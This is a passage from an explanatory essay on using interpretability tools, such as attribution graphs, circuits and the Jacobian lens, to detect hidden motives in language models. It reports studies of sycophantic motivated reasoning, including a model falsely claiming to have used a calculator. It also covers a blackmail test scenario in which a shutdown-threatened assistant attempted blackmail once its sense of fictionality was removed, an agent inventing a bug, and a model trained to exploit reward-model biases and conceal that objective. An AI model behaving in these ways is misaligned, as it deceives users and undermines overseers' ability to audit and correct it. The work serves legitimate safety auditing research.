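This makes it harder to show that a mechanism recurs. If investigators traced 40 conversations in which a model flattered someone, the same success rate would give them about ten useful graphs. Those ten would not be a random sample, because the method works better where attention and error nodes matter less. The same mechanism could appear in all ten and be absent from the other thirty. Tracing also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a graph's overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours, so 40 graphs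 would take 40 to 80 hours before any follow-up experiments.

Failing to find a hidden motive would be weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance of one, and their method would detect it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an unsuccessful search, the chance would still be about 16 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that a failed search should only very slightly reduce the estimated probability that a model is dangerous.

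Even when two graphs are readable, investigators may fail to recognise the same mechanism in both. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some prompts, and features became narrower as the dictionary grew. Two graphs of one mechanism can therefore contain different features, so investigators' count of how often the mechanism recurs is a lower bound.

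### Circuits for the same task

Researchers usually look for a circuit, the small part of a network responsible for a behaviour, using prompts in one narrow format. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this leaves it unclear whether a model that can handle other formats uses the same circuit for them.

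Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much circuits vary between prompts and between tasks. They used five models of up to four billion parameters and six tasks, including two-digit addition, true-or-false logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they wrote a second version with a different correct answer, estimated how much each unit of the network contributed to the difference, and kept the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units, and once with single neurons.

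A circuit is consistent if much of each prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent, with a median of 88.6 per cent of each prompt's circuit belonging to the task's. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Circuits of neurons were specific but not consistent. The median share was 3.9 per cent, and removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's. A different way of estimating contributions gave the same contrast.

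Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with SAE features for the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Extra harm in this table is a percentage of the model's normal accuracy, averaged over the six tasks.

| Unit | Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs across the task | Extra harm from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
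| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features were only slightly more consistent than neurons, and most of the improvement came from addition. Their main advantage was smaller circuits, with an average of 226 features per task circuit compared with 2,242 neurons.

Features that recur across prompts can be misleading. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. Removing the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that choose the name differ from prompt to prompt. Similarly, an investigator who kept only the features common to every flattering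 reply might find those that represent a chat between a user and an assistant, and miss those that produce the flattery.

The result also depends on the method. When Li and Subramani estimated contributions in two ways, the component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 would mean identical. Circuits that one of the methods produced for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Their tasks all have short answers, their models are small, and they did not test cross-layer transcoders, which might do better. But their results are a good reason not to assume that a circuit from one prompt is the model's way of doing the task.

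### Connections that hold for every prompt

Investigators can look at the connections between features that are the same for every prompt, instead of comparing many graphs. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders mainly to study these connections. The global weight from feature *s* to a later feature *t*, written $V_{s \to t}$, is the virtual weight between them at the same token, with no attention head involved. Global weights can reveal a general rule that no single graph would. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm.

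Most global weights are much harder to interpret because of interference, the accidental connections between features that share a residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their 18-layer model and checked about 150 million tokens of text. A significant proportion of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in that text. Such weights probably have no effect on what the model does.

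Their correction for how strongly two features tend to be active together, called target-weighted expected residual attribution, gives the adjusted weight

$$V^{\mathrm{adj}}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\, V_{s \to t}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in the sample. The fraction is the average activity of the source, with each token counted in proportion to the target's activity. In the invented network B, the weight from "the reader is a grader" to "agree with the user" is 1.5. If the grader feature is active at 2.0 whenever the model agrees, the adjusted weight is 3.0. A feature for tide tables might have an accidental weight of 4 to "agree", but if the two are never active together, its adjusted weight is 0.

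The same adjustment can hide a motive. Suppose network B usually agrees because users insist, and the grader feature is active at 2.0 in only 5 per cent of cases of agreement, with agreement equally strong in every case. The grader feature's adjusted weight is then 0.15, which puts it far down the list. Now suppose the grader feature always suppresses a feature for "point out the mistake". The two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is 0, however strong the suppression. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment handles inhibition poorly and can give great importance to tiny weights. Global weights of this kind also omit all effects that pass through attention, such as the effect of a grader mentioned earlier in the conversation.

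The connections among addition features were easier to interpret because Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 problems with numbers below 100 and see exactly which ones activated each feature. They had mislabelled some of these features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. A motive can't be checked this way, because nobody can list all the situations in which a model might flatter someone.

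### Splitting the weights themselves

Global weights describe the transcoder. Parameter decomposition works on the original model instead, by writing all its weights θ as a sum of components:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

Many sums would satisfy this equation, so researchers look for one whose components are each simple, with only a few needed to reproduce the model's output on any given input. For example, one component might store the capital of France and make no difference when the model adds two numbers. Researchers could remove that component from the weights and check whether the model loses only this fact.

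Parameter decomposition suits the search for a lasting goal because such a goal has to be in the weights, and because a component exists whether or not a particular prompt uses it. But different weights can do the same job. Olah notes, for example, that a network computes the same thing if its neurons are reordered, or if a neuron's input weights are scaled up and its output weights are scaled down to match. Weights also have to be interpreted together with the inputs the network usually receives, since these determine which neurons are active. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed parameter decomposition among approaches that had shown initial success in small-scale settings, which is far short of isolating a motive in a large language model.

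### What a circuit would have to show

Suppose investigators have a graph in which the grader feature promotes praise, and they suspect that the model has a lasting motive to please whoever rates it. They should first test the link between the feature and the praise in the original model, and judge the result by what the model writes. If they used a cross-layer transcoder, they should also check the intermediate step with per-layer transcoders, or replace the grader with another reader and see whether the reply changes to suit that reader.

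Researchers then need to look for the same link in other conversations, which they should choose before seeing any graphs. Because features split, researchers should compare what the features do rather than require identical ones. They should also report how many graphs were unreadable. For comparison, they need similar conversations in which nobody will rate the reply, so that they don't mistake features for the chat format for features of the motive.

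A mechanism that operates across many kinds of prompt could be either a motive or general machinery. A motive to please graders should operate in poetry, tax advice and debugging, but so does the general machinery that Li and Subramani found in their circuits. Removing general machinery makes a model worse at everything, whereas removing the motive should make it more willing to mention a mistake without making it worse at spotting one. Investigators therefore have to measure the model's ability and its choices separately.

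The most informative conversations are those in which the model's usual behaviour would defeat its supposed aim. If a grader says that she gives low marks for praise, a model that has only learned to praise will probably still do so, while a model whose goal is high marks should criticise. If the grader feature now promotes criticism, and inhibiting it brings back the praise, the circuit serves the goal of high marks rather than a habit of praising. If the model criticises but the grader feature plays no part, the model may still have that goal, but the circuit from the original graph does not explain the criticism.

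## When a represented outcome guides the choice of output

Such checks are easier when the supposed goal is only a line of verse or a few moves away, because investigators can watch the whole behaviour in one run. In several networks, researchers have found a representation of a future outcome and shown, by altering it, that the network's choices leading up to that outcome depend on the representation. These cases are the best evidence that something like a goal can have a location inside a network.

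### Choosing the end first

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features active on the word "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, and these activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to improvise by writing a sensible second line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

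To test this, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying the change at one token after another. The change affected the last word only when made at the line break. If the "green" feature simply made the word "green" more likely, we would expect it to work at least as well just before the end of the line.

The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which helps explain the word "like" in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the line ended with the injected word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model continued "Illuminating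 the peaceful night" without the injection and "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" injected. The new line makes sense, so the model wrote towards the planned word even though it broke the rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words it planned. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a similar case in a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, without using a transcoder. Given "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced its representation of "fight" with that of "light" before it wrote the end of the line, "the coming fight" became "the morning light", so the word before the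 rhyme changed as well as the rhyme.

Working towards a chosen ending is useful in writing verse but is a fault in arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. In the graph, however, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the 5 in the next step, through features for dividing by 5.

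The researchers checked this account in two ways. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's working consistently ended at the new one. They also gave the model a problem it could do, the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the root of 64. The model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. When the model had to find the cosine without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

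Lindsey and colleagues call the cosine case motivated reasoning, but acknowledge that the graph doesn't show why the model attends to the user's answer, because their method freezes attention. They conjecture that features for sycophancy, or for using hints, could be responsible. The model may be trying to agree with the user, or it may be treating the user's answer as the best evidence available when it can't calculate. Its behaviour on the square root fits both explanations, because a model that tends to agree might still defer to a clear calculation. Investigators could try to distinguish these explanations by attributing the 4 to someone who will never see the reply, or by adding that the calculation was probably wrong. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about the result before they computed the graph, so the case is weak evidence that an investigator without such a guess would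 notice this kind of reasoning.

### Moving the target of an agent

A game-playing network's aim is easier to see, because its moves lead to visible places on a board. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes divide. They used three measures of distance to predict whether the network would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed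 for the number of steps to it. They conclude that the network has more than one goal and that circumstances determine which it pursues.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 in which high values follow the cheese. They then replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent, so the channels seem to carry a little information about other things too.

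Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at this point to a large positive value often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. In small mazes, the network's average probability of taking each step towards the chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

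The channels represent where the cheese is. Editing them changes where the network heads, but the tendency to head for cheese comes from whatever later layers do with that information. Mini and colleagues also found circuits for the cheese goal but not for the corner goal.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a whole plan, not just a destination, in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance. It learned from 250 million moves, and its network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

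Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the network represents something about its own future moves. The predictions for all the squares usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaces a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, which allowed 15 more rounds, the routes predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

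To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels that it could solve by a short route or a longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the longer one. For comparison, they did the same with random directions of similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the longer route.

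| Layer altered | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path, probe directions | Box's path, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, though their success varied greatly between sets. Part of the effect may therefore come from merely disturbing the network. The gap is still large in most comparisons and is narrowest for the box's path in layer 1.

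An intervention counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so in each success the plan changed but the boxes still ended up on the targets. The plan is therefore a means the agent adopts for one level, and altering it does not affect whatever makes the agent push boxes onto targets in every level.

### Which representations are widely available

A goal that governs many kinds of choice has to influence many different computations. Gurnee and colleagues investigated which representations in a language model can do this. They started from words the model is disposed to produce, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ they computed

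$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t* affects the final-layer stream at token *t′*, which is either the same token or a later one. It is averaged over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying the averaged matrix by the matrix that converts the final stream into token scores gives a direction in layer ℓ for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "France" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to write "France" now or later. Averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from the use the model makes of it in one prompt.

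Only about 25 of these directions are active above chance at a typical token, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of the activations made up of a few such directions. It carries meaningful content mainly in the middle layers, and in the last few layers it mostly reflects the next token.

Their main test of availability was to swap one concept for another on many questions. Suppose the stream has a value of 3.0 along the direction for France and 0.2 along the one for China. The swap exchanges these two values and changes nothing else. After the swap, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for France's. If France were represented separately for each kind of question, one swap could not have changed all three answers. Across 16 kinds of question about countries,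 months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space.

The J-space also affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represents "spider" without writing it, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of the unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they prevented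 the change from re-entering the J-space. Because the J-space part is so small, an SAE could easily miss it.

Other computations hardly use the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks require information about the language, but they seem to use it in different forms.

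The network's weights partly explain why the J-space is so widely available. MLP layers in the middle of the network amplify J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random directions, whereas they amplify the outputs of single neurons about as much as random directions. Some attention heads also specialise in copying J-space contents from token to token.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience that we are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to questions they asked while the work was under way.

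The lens has one direction for each token, so it can miss a concept that has no one-word name. The researchers also cannot interpret some of its readouts. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could turn a harmful behaviour into a routine that bypasses the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does, so the lens might miss it.

### Momentary targets and standing motives

The planned "rabbit" is a momentary target, an outcome that a network represents while working towards it and does not need afterwards. A standing motive is whatever makes the network adopt such targets across situations. The "rabbit" feature passes the test of alteration but fails the test of stability, since the next couplet will need a different word. The position of the cheese and the route for a box are just as short-lived.

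A standing motive might still appear only as a series of momentary targets. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that their coding model derives each sub-task afresh when it needs it, and a model could choose which answer to aim for in the same way. Investigators would then learn more by varying the situation and recording which targets the model adopts than by studying one target closely. If the model in the cosine problem worked back from suggested answers only when the person suggesting them would read its reply, that would be evidence of a motive to please. Investigators would also have to find what selects the target, and that step was missing from the graph for the cosine problem.

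Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of replies even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. This is evidence that the model represents these concepts consistently across contexts, but not that they affect its replies.

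A motive may also affect behavior only in some circumstances. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As it read the emails, before writing anything, the lens showed "leverage", and later "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, and in the rest it often gave ethical reasons for not doing so. Its choices in the original runs therefore depended partly on representing the situation as artificial, so they are a poor guide to what it would do if it believed the situation was real.

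Gurnee and colleagues trained the closest thing to a standing motive in this work. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer in line with written ethical principles, without training its behaviour on the tasks themselves. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. Its reports on this work scored 0.07 for dishonesty on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 before training. The lens showed words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" more often than before. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22, while removing them from the original model left its score at 0.25.

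On a second benchmark, where hidden instructions told the model to mislead users, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the corresponding directions raised the score only to 0.23 and also made the original model worse, so the concepts accounted for less of the improvement than on the first benchmark. Both benchmarks concern honesty, and another language model did the scoring. With those reservations, the trained tendency meets all three conditions to some degree. It appears in varied situations, extends to choices that the training did not demonstrate, and weakens when researchers remove the concepts involved.

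Even here, only the weights persist between reports, so removing the 176 directions blocks their effect only while the researchers keep removing them.

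## A model trained to please reward models, traced from feature to output

Researchers can study a standing motive more easily if they know in advance what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, and to hide that it was doing so. They built it for an auditing game in which four teams of investigators tried to work out its objective. Lindsey and colleagues also examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder and attribution graphs, which lets researchers follow its hidden objective from a feature to the words of a reply.

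### How the model acquired its objective

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on an open model and describe it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. It began with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which the model read as ordinary training text. According to these documents, reward models have 52 odd preferences. They give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it is completely out of place, and lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. They also give extremely low scores to any reply admitting that flaws in training might have affected a model's behaviour.

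Marks and colleagues then trained the model on conversations, first to imitate replies that exploited the biases and then with reinforcement learning. They left five of the biases out of this training and penalised the model for mentioning reward-model biases. The conversations therefore taught the model to act on the belief it had acquired from the documents about what reward models score highly.

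During the second stage, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often, including the supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests a general aim, but the behaviour alone doesn't show what connects the biases inside the network.

### A concept attached to the Assistant

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining-style text, which included the invented documents but no conversations. One of the features represents the biases described in the fictional study. On pretraining text, it is active almost only in passages that mention the study or its biases.

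They then tested the feature on 100 short questions and statements in chat format, with one line labelled "Human" and the next labelled "Assistant". The feature was active on all 100. If it were active on fewer than 97 per cent of such prompts, the chance of this result would have been less than 5 per cent. When the researchers gave the model the same sentences without the labels, the feature was active on only one. That one asked for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems.

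Five more features seemed related to the biases, although the passages that activated them most were harder to interpret. They were active on 100, 19, 68, 92 and 100 per cent of the chat-format prompts, and on 0, 1, 0, 0 and 3 per cent of the plain ones.

Chat models are trained on transcripts in which a character called the Assistant replies to a user, and they generate text by writing that character's lines. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the concept of reward-model biases has become part of how the model represents the Assistant. They were surprised that the features for this concept were active in every conversation, not only in those where a bias was relevant. They think training on conversations most likely linked the concept to the Assistant because that was the simplest mechanism available. The biases cover code, poems, recipes, numbers and much else, so a single link from the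 chat format to the general concept could replace dozens of separate triggers.

Other features are attached to the chat format in the same way, including some in the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for the Assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features, so by default the model assumes that it cannot answer a question. Its general features for harmful requests are active mainly in conversations and seem to have formed during chat training. Attachment to the format is therefore a normal effect of chat training and doesn't make a feature suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues still suggest examining such features to audit a model's most ingrained characteristics.

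The plain sentences used for comparison lacked any dialogue as well as the word "Assistant", so the feature might respond to conversations in general. Transcripts of two other speakers would have distinguished this from a response to "Assistant" specifically. Gurnee and colleagues' result with the Jacobian lens, on a model with this kind of objective, has the same limitation.

The feature alone isn't enough to identify the model's goal either. A model trained on the same documents and then rewarded for avoiding all the biases might have the same feature, active on the same prompts, because it would need to represent the biases to avoid them.

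### From the feature to the words

To find out how the model uses the bias features, Lindsey and colleagues computed attribution graphs for three replies. In the first, the model writes a one-line poem at a user's request, then adds a rhyme about the pleasure of writing it. About 85 per cent of its sampled replies to this request had such an addition. The researchers traced the word "And", which begins the added text.

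In the graph, features for the chat format and for AI activate the bias features. The bias features and a group of poetry features together activate several groups of features for adding something to a text that seems finished. Two of these groups raise the probability of "And now", the first words of the extra rhyme.

This joint activation explains how a concept present in every conversation can produce a verse only after a poem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "add a closing verse" has a threshold of 1.0 and receives 0.7 from the bias features and 0.7 from the poetry features. After a poem, the total is 1.4 and the feature activates. After a question about tax, it receives only the 0.7 from the bias features and stays inactive. In a model without the hidden objective, it would stay inactive even after a poem, because the poetry features supply only 0.7.

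In the second reply, a user asks for some top law schools. The model lists five, then reminds the user to call 911 if they witness a crime. According to the documents, reward models favor this advice when the subject is law, another bias the model was never trained to exploit. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from the point where the list ends. The model mentioned 911 in 21 of them, and in 28 it urged the user to vote, a bias it had been trained to exploit. In the graph, the bias features and a group of law features together promote phrases such as "remember" and "by the way", and activate features for voting and for reporting emergencies or suspicious activity.

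Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited the bias features in the model itself. The table includes their third case, the chocolate in the soup. It gives the probability of such a continuation for the closing verse, and shares of 50 samples for 911 and voting.

| Behaviour | Did training reward it directly? | Before inhibition | After inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
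| Advice to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advice to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Best ingredient for a soup, in one word | Yes | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

The results for the verse and the 911 advice matter most because training never rewarded either behaviour. The features that are active in every conversation also help produce these two behaviours, which the model inferred from the documents. That would be hard to explain if each behaviour were a separately trained response.

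The documents connect advice to vote with political discussions, so a model that calculated exactly what a reward model would prefer would have had no reason to add it to a list of law schools. The bias features may instead make many kinds of additions that fit the biases more likely at once, with the subject of the conversation only loosely determining which ones appear.

### Two routes to chocolate

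In the soup reply, by contrast, the bias features promote "chocolate" only weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Features that are active in recipes unrelated to chocolate, such as the features for herbs and aromatics, have a stronger effect. They raise the probability of "chocolate" directly, without any contribution from the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training strengthened the general route through reward-model biases and also taught the model a "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate whenever the subject is food.

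The researchers found several parallel routes to the same output in almost every prompt they studied. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the sport Michael Jordan plays, one route to "basketball" starts from features for Jordan, and another starts from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general.

Reducing the bias features still changed the model's answer from "Chocolate" to "vegetables". The weak route may not have been decisive, though, because the researchers usually set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, which subtracts more than the feature had added. Suppose "chocolate" has a score of 5.0, of which the bias features contribute 1.0, and "vegetables" has a score of 3.5. Setting the bias features to zero leaves "chocolate" ahead at 4.0, but setting them to minus their original value lowers it to 3.0, and "vegetables" wins. So the experiment shows that the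 bias features can change the answer, but the model might have answered "Chocolate" without them. The same caution applies to the verse and the advice, though less strongly, because the researchers report no strong separate route in those cases.

Adding chocolate to soup is therefore partly a habit, which could outlast the aim that produced it. If a developer retrained the model until it no longer tended to please reward models, it might still recommend chocolate, and an auditor who measured the objective by counting chocolate recipes would wrongly conclude that the retraining had failed. The held-out behaviours are a better measure of the aim, because training had no opportunity to build a direct route for them. Advice to vote disappeared completely even though it was a trained behaviour, perhaps because the model has a direct route for it only in political conversations, where it would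 have learned the behaviour.

### Applying the three tests

The bias features do well on stability. They were present in nearly every short conversation the researchers tried, and in all three traced replies they pushed the model towards what the documents say reward models like. But these were single, short requests. A long task with tools, or a conversation in which pleasing a reward model conflicted with another aim, would be a harder test.

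Someone who found the main feature and read the passages on which it is active could predict that the model would exploit biases it was never trained to exploit, and two of the traced behaviours fit that prediction. However, all five held-out biases were in the documents, so a model that did whatever the fictional study described would exploit them too, even if it did not have the goal of pleasing reward models.

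A different test separates those two aims. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference of reward models, such as a liking for bullet points, then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the reply followed the preference. For comparison, they attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the gap between how often the original model followed reward models' preferences and how often it followed other people's grew by 11 percentage points over its training. This is evidence of an aim that extends beyond the list, though a modest one. None of the three traced replies was of this kind, so we don't know whether the same features produced the effect.

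Altering the features also gave the expected results, but Lindsey and colleagues report no comparison with equally strong changes to other features that are active in every conversation. Suppressing any large group of Assistant features might make the model less likely to add things to a finished reply. The experiments also only suppressed the bias features. If strengthening them in plain text made the model add closing verses to poems, that would be much stronger evidence of their role.

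These tests suggest that the objective lies mainly in the connections around a concept. Reading the documents was probably enough for the model to acquire a feature for reward-model biases. Training on conversations then seems to have added a link from the chat format to that feature, and links from the feature to particular additions in particular contexts. These links lie in the weights and would make the concept part of a motive. Lindsey and colleagues infer from the features' current inputs that conversation training added the first link. Tracing the model after it had read the documents but before it saw any conversations would test this directly.

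### What the investigators knew beforehand

Lindsey and colleagues knew the objective before they began. An auditor who didn't could list the features active in every conversation and not in plain text, but that list would probably include many innocent ones, such as those for declining questions or for the Assistant itself. The auditor would then have to notice the one about reward models, which might not be difficult, because the passages that activate it most discuss the fictional study by name. The other five related features were much less clear, and an auditor whose dictionary lacked the first one might have missed them.

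The transcoder had also been trained on the invented documents. A transcoder learns features from its training text, so one trained only on ordinary web text might have had no feature for the study, and the model's use of the concept might have ended up in error nodes. An auditor of an unfamiliar model can't ensure that the training text covers a subject nobody has thought of. But the transcoder wasn't trained on any conversations, so the feature's activity in all 100 of them came from the model, not from the transcoder's training.

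Implanting an objective may also make it unusually easy to find. The training documents here described the biases explicitly and repeatedly as findings of one study, which gave the model a distinct concept that its behaviour could attach to. If a model learned to flatter its users through ordinary training, no document would have introduced its aim, and it might have no corresponding feature. Narrow training also leaves strong traces in a model's activations, detectable even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on implanted behaviours can vary significantly with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

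The three replies cover four of the 52 biases. Since the method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, these could be the cases where it works best. The model might exploit some of the other 48, such as discouraging visits to the doctor, mostly by direct routes like the one for chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues describe such successes as cases where an auditor might "get lucky", and they expect their current method to miss much that matters for safety.

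### A public copy of the model

Some of these objections can be tested on the copy that Sheshadri and colleagues made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used the same documents, but for the training on conversations they gave the model pairs of replies and made the one that exploited more biases more likely. They also tried training the model to imitate only the better replies, as Marks and colleagues had done before their reinforcement learning. With imitation alone, the copy exploited the held-out biases less than it had after training on just the documents. Their filter may have let through some conversations in which a held-out bias was relevant but the reply ignored it, which would have taught the model to ignore it too. Seemingly minor details of training can therefore affect whether a model acquires a general aim.

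They examined the copy with a public SAE from Goodfire, which had been trained on the ordinary Llama model without the documents. They ranked its features by how active they were at the start of the Assistant's replies and inspected the top 20. One was active wherever the copy exploited a bias, for instance when it added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or gave a number with needless decimal places. It was also active on the invented documents. This partly answers the objection about training text, since an SAE trained without the documents still contained a feature that linked the behaviours.

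But an auditor relying on a label for the feature might have dismissed it, because in the ordinary Llama model it responds mainly to technical content, such as chemistry and machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report altering the feature, so its activity may accompany the behaviour without causing it. They ran no auditing game with the copy and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

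There are also reasons to doubt that the copy has the same general aim as the original. On the test with news articles, it followed new preferences only slightly more often when they belonged to reward models than to someone else, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. It also didn't hide its objective until the researchers trained it to. Before that, when a user asked about its habit of giving odds as well as percentages, it blamed biases in reward models. It even added that reward models give such admissions extremely negative scores. A model that was consistently trying to please reward models should have kept quiet. After training against a program that tried to extract confessions, it described the odds as simply a format it found helpful.

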